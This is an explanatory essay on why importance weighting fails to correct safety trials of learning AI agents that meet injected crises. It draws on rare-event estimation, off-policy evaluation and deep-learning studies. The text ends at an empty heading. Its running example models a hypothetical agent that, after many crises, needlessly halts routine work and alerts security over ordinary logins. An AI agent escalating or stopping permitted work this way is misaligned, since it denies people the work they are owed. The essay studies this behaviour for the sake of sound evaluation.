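# Why reweighting cannot undo the effects of oversampled crises on learning AI agents

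## Why crises are oversampled and what reweighting does

Oversampling, in the testing of AI agents, means putting rare, high-stakes events into a trial more often than they would occur in real use. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on its own, for example by editing files, running code or sending messages. Most of this work is routine, but a small part involves crises, such as a security breach or an instruction that would do serious harm if the agent followed it. People who deploy an agent want to know how it handles both before it has been at work for months. Testers therefore compress the months into a short trial, add extra crises, and then apply importance weights, a standard statistical correction, so that the results reflect the proportions found in real use.

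Reweighting corrects for oversampled crises if the agent stays the same throughout the trial. It does not fully correct for them if the agent keeps notes or updates itself, because weighting the results afterwards does not give the agent the history it would have had with fewer crises.

### Why a short trial misses the crises

The natural rate, p, is how often crises would occur per task in real deployment. If p = 0.001, a trial of 1,000 tasks will contain one crisis on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Testers would need roughly 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would also learn little from a single crisis, because an agent that fails a tenth of its crises has a 90% chance of getting through it.

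Estimating the rate of failed crises takes far more tasks than observing one. Art Owen's lectures on sampling methods, *Monte Carlo* (2018), give the rule of thumb that estimating a probability ε with a standard error of ε/10 takes about 100/ε independent draws. If one task in 1,000 is a crisis and the agent fails 10% of crises, a failed crisis comes up once in 10,000 tasks, so the estimate needs about a million tasks. Few testers can stage that many realistic tasks. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a much smaller sample, the estimate for a sufficiently rare event will almost certainly be zero, which is easy to mistake for safety.

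Rare failures still matter because deployed models answer so many queries. A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, will produce one a day on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make this calculation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and show how much a small sample can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When they sampled one answer per request, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer, but with 10,000 answers per request, 74% drew at least one.

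So testers raise the rate of crises in the trial. This injected rate, written q, is the number of crises per task. With q = 0.05, a trial of 1,000 tasks contains about 50 crises instead of one, enough to show how the agent tends to fail and roughly how often. But the raw results then reflect a crisis rate fifty times too high.

### Frozen agents and learning agents

Whether reweighting can repair this depends on what the agent carries from one task to the next. Nothing in the trial can change a frozen agent, so it handles the 600th task exactly as it would have if that task had come first. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, describes how developers usually train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. An evaluation of a frozen model remains valid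 until the next version comes out, since users get the same model that the evaluators tested.

A learning agent is one whose later behaviour depends on its earlier tasks. The experience can persist in three places. The first is the context, the text that the model has before it while it works, which may still include the previous tasks if the session has not ended. Then there is stored memory: notes, records and saved procedures that the agent writes during one task and retrieves during another, perhaps weeks later. Finally there are the model weights, the numerical parameters that training sets and that some systems go on adjusting during use. (Model weights have nothing to do with importance weights, apart from the unlucky name.)

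Oxford AIGI, by contrast, reserves "continual learning" for changes to the model's weights and treats memory as looking things up. The reason is practical, since an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. For the present question, though, memory has to count as learning. A note that an agent wrote after its twelfth crisis can change how it handles an ordinary task much later, and the statistical effect is the same whether the influence came through a text file or the weights.

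*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, uses a definition that covers all of this. It describes the agent at step t by its parameters, its memory and context, its tools and skills, and its workflow. After each task, an update rule may use what the agent did and the feedback it received to turn that state into the state for step t + 1, so that "past events become future causes". Tools and workflows that an agent has saved for itself count as stored memory in the threefold division above. The survey also notes that the parameters of deployed language models mostly stay fixed, so the learning that testers are most likely to encounter today happens through context and memory.

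The same model can therefore be frozen in one trial and learning in another. An agent with fixed parameters is frozen if testers wipe its context and memory after every task, but it is a learning agent if they let it keep a notebook between tasks.

### The event weight

Take the frozen agent first. Let x stand for a task, p(x) for the probability of that task in deployment, q(x) for its probability in the trial, and f(x) for the chance that the agent fails it. The figure the testers want is the natural failure rate:

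μ = Σ p(x) f(x)

The trial draws its tasks from q, so a plain average of the results estimates Σ q(x) f(x), which is too high if the agent fails crises more often than ordinary tasks. The remedy is to multiply each result by the event weight of its task:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A task that the trial presents fifty times too often then counts for a fiftieth. The expected value of one weighted result is

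Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = μ

because q(x) cancels. Every task in the trial has this same expectation, and so does their average. That is what statisticians mean by calling the estimate unbiased: a single trial may come out high or low, but the mean over many repetitions of the trial is the true natural rate.

The proof requires few assumptions. The main one, which Owen states, is that q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x) f(x) is. This means the trial must be able to produce every task that the agent might fail in deployment. If a kind of crisis never appears in the trial, reweighting cannot correct for its absence.

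The testers also have to know p, which they can usually only estimate. The weight on a crisis is proportional to p, so if crises are twice as common as the testers believe, the weighted result will count only half the failures that crises cause. A single weight for all crises works only if the staged ones resemble the natural ones. Where testers have picked unusually severe cases, they need a separate weight for each kind of crisis.

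Writing the failure chance as f(x) also assumes that it depends only on the task x, and not on the task's place in the trial or what came before it. This is true by definition for a frozen agent.

### The running example

Let the frozen agent fail 10% of crises and 0.1% of ordinary tasks, with p = 0.001, q = 0.05 and 1,000 tasks as before. A crisis gets the weight 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. An ordinary task gets 0.999/0.95, or about 1.052, slightly more than one because the extra crises have pushed some ordinary tasks out of the trial. On average the trial then comes out as follows:

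| Kind of task | Tasks in trial | Failures | Event weight | Tasks after weighting | Failures after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 50 | 5 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 950 | 0.95 | 1.052 | 999 | 0.999 |
| All | 1,000 | 5.95 | | 1,000 | 1.099 |

The raw failure rate is about 0.6%, more than five times too high. The weighted rate is about 0.11%, which matches the rate at the natural proportions (0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0.1%).

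Oversampling improves precision only for failures in crises, which contribute 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate of 0.11%. At the natural rate, a trial of 1,000 tasks would measure that contribution with a standard error about three times as large as the contribution itself. With 50 crises in the trial, weighted back to their natural rate, the standard error falls to a little under half the contribution. Testers would need about 50,000 tasks at the natural rate to do as well. The trial contains about one ordinary failure with or without oversampling, so the standard error of the overall rate is still nearly as large as the rate itself. A more precise overall figure would require more ordinary tasks.

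### Weighted estimates in practice

Tests of driverless cars offer the closest precedent for injected crises. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, simulated 2,000 km of natural highway traffic for each of two driving models and saw no accidents. They then made nearby cars perform dangerous moves at selected moments, changing fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the car under test. In this altered traffic, the second model had 0.046 accidents per 400-metre test. Weighting reduced this to the equivalent of one accident in about 1.5 million miles, and for all five types of accident the weighted rates matched those from natural traffic within the precision of the study. Estimating the second model's accident rate took about 23,000 tests in the altered traffic, compared with 141 million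 in natural traffic.

Researchers have recently applied the same ratio to a language model's outputs instead of the tasks it receives. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) ask how often a model will produce a very rare output by chance. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and draws each one at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. Yang and colleagues adjust a copy of the model until the rare output becomes common. They then sample from the altered copy and weight each output y by p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

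These weights can become a problem because of their size. For an output of 50 tokens, the weight is a product of 50 ratios, one per token, so modest mismatches multiply into enormous weights. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives a product of the same form for control systems that act over many steps. Yang and colleagues address this problem by penalising the altered version during training for differing too much from the original.

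The researchers tested the method on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with probabilities down to about one in a billion. They chose mostly simple events, such as a continuation of "Once upon a time" containing the token "Sorceress", because they could compute the true probabilities separately and check the estimates against them. For one group of ten events, each with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 weighted samples were enough to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repeated estimates. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the altered version, the method was more than 800 times as efficient.

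The method saves fewer samples when the event is more complicated. For outputs that must contain three given words in any order, it reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of at most 196, and for the more common combinations the training took more computation than it saved. A token is also only a stand-in for harm, and both models are far smaller than those that now work as agents. Angell and colleagues study harmful answers, which are closer to the real concern, though the events they consider are less rare. They use a similar method, with an altered model that is more willing to give harmful answers, and match brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples are enough for them to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

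In each of these studies, the system under test stays fixed. Yang and colleagues use an altered version of the model to produce the surplus of rare outputs, and use the unchanged original only to calculate how probable each output was. The driving models of Feng and colleagues did meet the surplus dangers, but they carried nothing from one test into the next. Training, however, changes the system. In *Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments*, Arief, Timmerman and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have typically used importance sampling only for evaluation, and that driving agents trained on too many extreme scenes have become worse at common ones. The injected rate of extreme scenes had changed how those agents behaved.

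A learning agent in the running example is in a similar position. It meets about 50 crises, whereas in deployment it would have met about one, and it can apply what it learns from each to the tasks that follow, including the 950 ordinary ones.

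## Why correct weights leave the agent's history uncorrected

An event weight corrects how much a task counts in the results. But a learning agent's result on its 600th task also depends on the 599 tasks before it, and the 600th task's weight does not account for those.

### The bias that remains

Write X_t for the t-th task and S_t for the agent state after it, meaning everything the agent carries forward in its context, stored memory and model weights. The agent starts in a fresh state S_0, and each task changes the state according to an update rule U:

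S_t = U(S_{t−1}, X_t)

The chance of failure now depends on both the task and the agent's state when it starts the task, so f(x) becomes f(S_{t−1}, X_t). A frozen agent is the special case in which U always returns S_0. We assume for now that testers draw each task independently of the earlier ones.

Let g(s) = Σ_x p(x) f(s, x). This is the failure rate that an agent held in state s would show over the natural mix of tasks. Let d_q(s, t) be the chance that an agent in the trial is in state s just before task t, and d_p(s, t) the same chance in deployment. The expected weighted result of task t is then

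Σ_s d_q(s, t) Σ_x q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(s, x) = Σ_s d_q(s, t) g(s)

The q(x) cancels, as it did for the frozen agent, and the natural mix of tasks comes back. Nothing cancels d_q(s, t). The testers wanted the same sum with d_p(s, t) in its place, so the error that remains is

Bias at task t = Σ_s [d_q(s, t) − d_p(s, t)] · g(s)

and the bias of the whole estimate is the average of this over all T tasks. Repeating the trial does not reduce it, because every repetition draws its agents from the same crisis-heavy states. The bias disappears if the agent is frozen, or if the states that crises produce have the same failure rate as the others. It could also disappear by luck, if surplus crises made the agent worse at some tasks and better at others by exactly the same amount.

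### Needless escalation in the running example

Suppose the agent in the running example now learns. Each crisis it has seen adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that it needlessly escalates an ordinary task, for instance by halting its work and alerting the security team over a routine login. An agent that has seen no crises never does this. The rule is hypothetical, and real agents may respond quite differently.

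In the trial, with q = 0.05 and 1,000 tasks, the number of crises the agent has already seen rises from zero to about 50 and averages 25. The average chance of needless escalation is therefore 25 × 0.2%, or 5%. In deployment, with p = 0.001, the agent has seen an average of 0.5 crises, so the average chance is 0.1%.

Event weights do not close this gap. The trial contains about 47 needless escalations among its 950 ordinary tasks. Each ordinary task has a weight of 1.052, so the weighted count is about 50 per 1,000 tasks, compared with one in deployment. Weighting moves the estimate slightly further from the truth because it correctly gives more influence to ordinary tasks, where the needless escalations occur. Under this rule, the bias is about 0.002 × (q − p) × T/2, or 4.9 percentage points, and it grows with the length of the run.

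The 5% could serve as a forecast for a longer deployment, but only if the number of crises is all that matters. An agent would meet about 50 crises in 50,000 natural tasks, and under the invented rule its needless escalations over that period would also average 5%. However, it would have done nearly 50,000 ordinary tasks between those crises, compared with 950 for the agent in the trial.

### Excursions and alternative lives

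A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers often want to judge one way of choosing actions, the target policy, from data gathered under a different policy. The weights use the same algebra as those in a crisis trial, but they correct for the agent's choices rather than the testers' choice of events.

Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of correction in *Online Off-policy Prediction*. "Posterior" corrections adjust for the action taken in the current state but not for how the system reached that state. "Prior" corrections multiply the importance sampling ratios over the history so far. With posterior corrections alone, the estimate describes an "excursion", in which the target policy takes over from the state the old policy reached. With full prior corrections, it describes an "alternative life", in which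 the system had followed the target policy from the start.

Event weights give the excursion figure, which estimates how agents with a crisis-heavy past would perform if their next task came from natural work. This is useful for an agent that has just been through a long emergency, but people about to deploy a fresh agent need the alternative-life figure, which estimates how agents would perform if they had done natural work all along.

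The distinction also matters in training language models. Many systems use one piece of software to generate a model's answers and another to update the model, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Han and Hu (2026) compare two corrections for this in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. A separate weight for each token corrects the choice of that token, but the preceding text still follows the generating software's distribution. A single weight for the whole sequence gives an unbiased estimate for the real objective. On long records of agents at work, however, these weights can span several orders of magnitude, and a few samples then dominate the average.

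### Weighting the whole run

Whole-run weights are the best reply to the argument so far. The testers give each run one weight, the natural probability of its full sequence of events divided by the probability of that sequence in the trial:

W = [p(X_1) / q(X_1)] × [p(X_2) / q(X_2)] × … × [p(X_T) / q(X_T)]

Weighting each run by W gives unbiased estimates even for a learning agent. The probability of a run is the probability of its events multiplied by the probability that the agent behaves as it did, given those events and its own past. The second factor is the same in the trial and in deployment, so it cancels from the ratio and only W remains. Testers can therefore compute W without knowing how the agent learns. For any quantity h that they can measure on a complete run, the expected trial average of W × h equals the natural average of h.

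They do need to know the probabilities of whole sequences, including any tendency of crises to cluster. Every history that could occur in deployment must also be possible in the trial. A trial that guarantees at least one crisis per run fails this condition in the running example, since 37% of natural runs of 1,000 tasks contain no crises.

The number of runs needed for a precise estimate depends on how unequal the weights are. The usual measure is their second moment, the expected value of W². With only two kinds of task, and independent draws, each task contributes a factor of

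q · (p/q)² + (1 − q) · [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]² = p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q)

Putting this over a common denominator gives (p² + q − 2pq) / [q(1 − q)], which equals 1 + (p − q)² / [q(1 − q)]. Over T independent tasks the factors multiply:

E[W²] = [1 + (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))]^T

If p = q, the second moment is one and every run counts fully. Otherwise it grows exponentially with T. Dividing the number of runs by the second moment gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of natural runs that would be equally informative. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews results showing that a sample much larger than the second moment guarantees accuracy.

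The guarantee can ask for more than is necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in many settings the number needed is roughly exp(L), where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight under the natural distribution. One of their examples has the same two-outcome form as the crisis trial, and its variance formula agrees with the one above. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies their result to rare events, notes that exp(L) never exceeds the second moment and can be far below it. For runs of 1,000 tasks with p = 0.001, the two measures come out as follows:

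| Injected rate q | Average crises per run | Second moment of W | exp(L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.4 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 25 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 3,500 | 840 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 84 million | 11 million |
| 0.05 | 50 | 2.6 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

Testers can therefore correct for mild oversampling. At q = 0.002, 100 runs are statistically equivalent to about 61 natural runs and contain twice as many crises as 100 natural runs would. But at q = 0.05, testers would need about 10^20 runs even by the less demanding measure.

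### Which runs count

At q = 0.05, removing one crisis from a run multiplies its weight by about 53. A run with no crises has a weight of about 7 × 10^21, and a typical run with 50 has a weight of about 10^−64. The estimate depends on runs with three crises or fewer. These make up about 98% of natural runs but only about one in 10^18 trial runs, so in practice the testers will never see one.

If testers repeated the trial 1,000 times, the run with the fewest crises would probably have about 30. The simple weighted average would then be practically zero, making the agent look perfectly safe. Many testers would instead divide by the sum of the weights, so that the weights add up to one. The estimate would then come almost entirely from the one or two runs with the fewest crises, and would be about 3%, thirty times the true figure.

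The usual warning sign, a high estimated variance, can also fail to appear. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, however hard the problem is, the variance estimated from the weighted sample is likely to fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on that tolerance. In one of their simulations, the estimated error stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million and was misleading about the real error. They suggest checking the largest single weight's share of the total weight, and trusting the estimate only if the expected share is small, say below 0.01. They expect this check to work for many natural problems, though they also construct a case where it fails. In the crisis trial, the check would immediately flag the estimate as unreliable.

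Another common remedy is to cap the largest weights or drop the samples that have them. *Beyond Precision* (2026), a paper on language-model training, says both methods reduce variance but add bias. Neither would help at q = 0.05, where the runs with large weights are missing from the sample.

Even if the testers could complete 10^21 runs, which would make the weighted average correct, each agent would still be shaped by its own run. An agent that has lived through 50 crises needlessly escalates 10% of ordinary tasks. Giving its run a weight of 10^−64 removes it from the average but doesn't change the agent, so anyone who saved and deployed it would still see needless escalation on 10% of ordinary tasks. The average is correct because a few other agents happened to have natural-looking histories, which a trial at the natural rate would produce almost every time.

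### The curse of horizon

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this exponential growth the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps in a run. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove that under fairly general conditions the whole-run weight shrinks to zero with probability one as the run gets longer. Its expected value still remains exactly one, because increasingly rare runs have increasingly large weights. They also show that the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially.

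They then examine two ways of shortening the product. The first weights the result at task t using only the ratios up to t, because later events cannot affect earlier results. In the running example, the second moment is about 12 for the 50th task and about 140 for the 100th. Testers could therefore learn how a natural agent behaves in its first few dozen tasks, but not after several hundred. For the total over a run, shortening the weights can even increase the variance. In a two-step example from Liu and colleagues, the variance doubles from 0.12 to 0.24 because the errors at different steps reinforce one another.

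The second way replaces the product with the probability that the system is in its current state at that time under the target policy, divided by the same probability under the policy that collected the data. If these ratios are bounded and known, the variance grows only with the square of the horizon. For a crisis trial, the corresponding ratio is d_p(s, t) / d_q(s, t), which corrects the term that event weights do not correct.

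How much this helps depends on what the agent retains. In the running example, it doesn't help if testers compare agents at the same task number, because the count of past crises already determines the weight. Testers could do much better by pooling all the tasks in a run, because agents early in the trial have also seen few crises. With pooled ratios, the second moment falls to about 24. But pooling assumes that an agent that met its first crisis on its tenth task behaves like one that met its first after 900 quiet tasks. It also requires testers to describe the agent's state by a single number, whereas a real agent's state includes the full text of its context and notes, and nobody knows the probability of each possible text.

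Reweighting is easier for an agent that forgets. If the agent's behaviour depends only on the last 20 tasks, including the current one, the weight for each result needs 20 ratios instead of up to 1,000, and the weight's second moment at q = 0.05 is about 2.7. An agent whose context is cleared every 20 tasks would meet this condition, unless it wrote permanent notes. *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (2022) develops a different method that also avoids the curse of horizon for policies with short memories, though the resources it needs may grow exponentially with the number of past and future observations it uses.

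### Learners and logged data

A separate line of work uses records of past decisions to predict how a learning algorithm would perform once deployed. In *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) explain why methods for evaluating fixed policies do not work for learning algorithms. Researchers cannot train the algorithm on 70% of the records and test it on the rest, because in real use it would have gathered different data. Mandel and colleagues also reject importance sampling because its variance is "unusably high" over hundreds of steps.

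Their solution is to select the experience before the algorithm learns from it. They propose three versions:

- The queue method sorts recorded outcomes by situation and action. When the algorithm chooses an action, it receives the next outcome from the matching queue, and the evaluation stops when that queue is empty. This requires a known list of situations that capture everything relevant about the past, but not the probabilities behind the recorded choices.
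- Per-state rejection sampling accepts or discards recorded actions at random, so that the accepted ones follow the algorithm's own probabilities. It needs the same list of situations and the recorded probabilities as well.
- Per-episode rejection sampling accepts or discards whole episodes. It needs no list of situations, but it does need the recorded probabilities. The algorithm updates itself as it goes through an episode, and if the episode is rejected, the researchers restore its earlier state.

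In all three methods, the data the algorithm retains come from the distribution it would have met in real use, given its history so far. But the records run out. The team tested the methods on data from 11,550 players of an educational game about fractions, with episodes of only three or four decisions. With four decisions per episode and an algorithm that randomised its choices more, the per-episode method could follow the algorithm for about 260 episodes on average and the per-state method for about 174. In a standard test problem with 20 steps per episode, the per-episode method did far worse than the other two. Accepting or rejecting a whole episode has the same problem with products of ratios as weighting one.

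Mandel and colleagues also explain why they did not keep every record and weight it. This would work in theory, but it would require tracking every state the algorithm might be in, with and without each piece of data, which is computationally intractable. Event weighting in a crisis trial tracks only one of these states, the one that contains all the crises.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, show how much selecting records, rather than weighting them, can reduce variance. They study problems such as choosing news articles for visitors to a website, where each visitor arrives independently of the algorithm's earlier choices. Suppose the records come from choosing uniformly among K options. Over T steps, weighting whole sequences gives a variance on the order of T × K^T / n, where n is the number of records. Replaying the records to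 the algorithm, and letting it learn only from those that match its choices, gives about K × T / n. With two options and 100 steps, K^T is about 10^30. This reduction depends on the visitors being independent, so it would not carry over directly to a medical patient, whose condition depends on earlier treatment.

Their own method refines the replay by using rejected records as well as accepted ones to estimate how well the algorithm would do at its current point in history. It adds only the accepted records to that history, so the algorithm can be scored on an event that it never learns from.

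Small errors in the selection matter more for a learner than for a fixed policy. *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2012), the earlier paper that introduced the method, allows a small bias ε at each step to accept more records. Each error enters the simulated history and can affect every later round, so the bias in the total over T rounds may reach the order of ε × T². In the running example, which follows the same pattern, 1,000 tasks produce about 49 surplus escalations and 2,000 would produce nearly 200. The paper also notes that a single simulated history can be far from the expected result however long it is, so an accurate estimate needs many separate histories.

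Applying selection to crises would mean discarding most of them before the agent sees them. From a stream with q = 0.05, testers would keep every ordinary task and about 1.9% of the crises, so a stream of 1,000 tasks would leave 950 ordinary ones and about one crisis. The agent's history would then contain crises at their natural rate, but the testers would again have too few crises, which is why they oversampled.

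Even a cleverer calculation may not be able to extract the natural result from crisis-heavy records alone. In *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) report mostly negative results for a related problem, in which part of the situation is hidden and policies depend on the whole observed past. Treating the entire history as the state makes the density ratios grow exponentially with the horizon. They also prove that methods that consult the policy only on histories in the records cannot, in general, avoid needing impractically large samples.

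Methods that build a model of the environment can do better, under certain assumptions about how well the data cover and reveal the hidden situation. They generate new histories from the model and work out what the policy would do in each. Testers of an AI agent can do the equivalent by running the agent itself through new histories with few crises. The result concerns worst cases, and a particular agent may be simpler, but it shows that the missing information is how the agent would respond to histories that the trial never gave it.

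The remaining option is to model how experience changes performance. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that can do a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the reward for both the next day. In records from a robot that mostly ran, the reward for walking falls over time, and correcting only for each day's choice would wrongly predict the same decline for a robot that always walked.

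Chandak and colleagues therefore correct twice, once for what the robot would have earned each day and again for how its performance would have changed from one day to the next. They assume that performance changes according to a fixed pattern and that they can predict the next change from past performance. In the crisis trial, ordinary tasks correspond to walking and crises to running. Testers who knew that each crisis adds 0.2 percentage points could calculate the natural figure of 0.1% without any weights. To estimate such a rule from the trial, they would have to assume that the first crisis in a quiet year affects the agent the same way as the first of fifty in a short trial.

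## Weighting the agent's updates and memories instead

Testers could also apply the event weights while the agent is learning, so that each crisis in the trial changes it only a fiftieth as much as usual. If this worked, an agent that had met 50 crises would be in roughly the same state as one that had met a single crisis in deployment, and applying event weights to the results would then be enough to correct them. The method works for an agent that learns by averaging. It is less reliable for neural networks, and it can't be applied to an agent that learns by writing notes, because a note has no numerical update to multiply by a weight.

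### Running averages and value tables

Suppose the agent keeps an estimate, c, of how often crises occur. After each task it moves c a fraction α of the way toward the latest observation I, which is 1 for a crisis and 0 for an ordinary task:

c ← c + α(I − c)

In the trial, the average value of I is q, so c settles around 0.05. Now multiply the observation by its event weight:

c ← c + α(wI − c)

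A crisis then counts as 0.02 instead of 1. Because q cancels as before, the average value of wI is p. As a result, c settles around the natural rate of 0.001, even though the agent has met about 50 crises.

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the same correction to teach a system to prepare for server failures. The system runs services for mobile users on nearby servers. It decides where to move each service as the user travels, and whether to keep a backup on another server. Failures are so rare that a system trained at the natural rate may learn that backups aren't worth the cost. *FIRE* therefore trains the system in a simulator where failures happen more often, at a rate that reflects their share of the expected costs.

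Their method is a form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. Each update moves one entry toward w × (the immediate result + the estimated value of what follows), the same form as the weighted running average. They prove that the table converges to the optimal values for the natural failure rate, even though the simulator produces far more failures.

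The proof assumes that the designers know the true failure rate and that the simulated rate stays far enough from zero and one to keep the weights bounded. It also assumes that the steps shrink at a suitable pace over an unlimited number of updates, whereas a trial of 1,000 tasks may end long before the table has settled. The proof covers only the table. For larger problems, Siew and colleagues replace the table with a linear formula or a neural network, and they support those versions with simulations.

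In their simulations, ordinary Q-learning did not learn to avoid the high costs of failures when failures occurred at the natural rate. They also want a system that is ready for failures, whereas testers want to predict how the deployed agent will behave, including what it will have failed to learn. An agent trained on weighted crises may be better prepared than the natural agent it is supposed to represent.

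### Large steps and rescaled steps

Weighted updates can produce the right average state without producing any realistic agents. For example, an agent might have an alarm level that starts at 0, moves halfway to 1 with each crisis, and stays the same during ordinary tasks. After 1,000 natural tasks, 37% of agents have met no crisis and are still at 0, another 37% have met one and are at 0.5, and the rest are at 0.75 or higher. The average is 0.39, but no agent is at that level.

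With weighted updates, each crisis in the trial closes 1% of the remaining gap instead of half of it. The average after 1,000 tasks is again 0.39, but nearly every trial agent is close to that figure, a level no natural agent could have. If agents escalate needlessly once their level reaches 0.5, 63% of natural agents will do so by the end, compared with fewer than 1% of trial agents.

The two averages agree only because each crisis moves the level by a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. In a neural network, an example's effect depends on the current parameters in a much more complicated way, so even the averages can differ. The problem is smaller when each event changes the agent very little and the trial is long.

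The software that trains a network can also cancel the weights. For each parameter, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would most quickly reduce the error. Adam, a widely used training method, divides the recent average of that gradient by its recent typical size. If only crises affect a certain parameter, weighting multiplies every gradient for that parameter by 0.02, but the division removes this factor, so the parameter moves about as far as it would have without weights. Where crises and ordinary tasks affect the same parameter, some of the weighting still has an effect.

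Importance resampling avoids both problems by changing which examples the agent learns from. The training software stores the agent's experience, draws examples from it in proportion to their weights, and then makes ordinary, full-size updates. In the running example, 1,000 draws would include about one crisis, which would have its full effect. *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction* (2019) also favors resampling because very large weights can make learning unstable, while very small ones produce updates that change almost nothing. In its experiments, which included a simple grid world and a car-racing simulator, resampling needed fewer updates than weighting and worked with a wider range of step sizes.

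Like event weights on the results, this kind of resampling does not correct for how the agent reached each situation. If a recent crisis was still in the agent's context during an ordinary task, it may have changed what the agent did, and the stored record of that task will include any such change. The agent can then learn from the crisis's after-effects even when resampling leaves out the crisis itself.

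Repeated passes over the store also make the crisis examples much more varied than a natural agent's, although their number is right. In 20 passes, the software will draw about 20 crises, of which 16 or 17 will be different. A natural agent that had met one crisis would go over that same crisis 20 times.

### Networks that fit every example

The effect of weights can also fade when training makes many passes over the same data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, with weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs. This effect faded over 1,000 passes, and for most of the weights the networks ended up indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

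Networks trained with different weights also came to agree about individual pictures. On average, 82% of them gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights but different random starting values. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses majority votes among nine networks, which makes agreement more likely. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained with Adam, and when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

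The likely explanation is that weights only matter when a model cannot fit every example. A simple model that cannot fit them all will tend to get the low-weight ones wrong, but a large network can fit them all. Earlier theory on linear models, which prompted the experiments, shows that training eventually places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The boundary therefore depends on where those examples lie, not on their weights.

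In a crisis trial, the surplus is about 49 different crises, each a new example for the network to fit. A small weight slows the fitting but leaves the example in the data.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later proved that if a straight boundary can separate the examples without error, the weights affect how quickly training approaches the final boundary but not where it lies. The paper's bound on the remaining distance shrinks only logarithmically with the number of training steps, so the weights may matter for a long time in practice. If no such boundary exists, different weights lead to different final solutions. The paper also shows that stopping training early, or strongly penalising large parameter values, preserves the weights' effect in neural networks.

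The second of these remedies is L2 regularization, which prevents a network from becoming ever more confident about examples it already gets right. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, each restored part of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. But how much of the effect L2 regularization restored depended on the strength of its penalty. Testers who wanted a crisis to count for exactly one-fiftieth would have to find the penalty strength that achieved this, and they would have no natural agent to check the result against.

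A replication by Vo (2025), *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, also found that the effect of the weights faded during training. After about 230 passes through the data, networks trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs labeled the same proportion of images as dogs regardless of the weighting, at ratios of up to 128 to 1. L2 regularization again restored some of the effect, but only when the training data was balanced.

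Vo then removed most of the cats or most of the dogs, in ratios of up to 16 to 1, and used weights to compensate. This is closer to the situation in a crisis trial. The networks favoured the more common animal, and weighting did not help, with or without L2 regularization. On a much simpler artificial dataset, weighting corrected the imbalance for both a linear model and a small network.

These experiments made hundreds of passes over a fixed set of examples. If an agent's model makes one small update after each task, the weights on its examples would probably keep much of their effect, because training would stop long before that effect faded. The problem is more serious for an agent that retrains repeatedly on a small log of its own work. None of the studies trained an agent on crises, so applying their results to either case is an inference.

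### From incident note to standing rule

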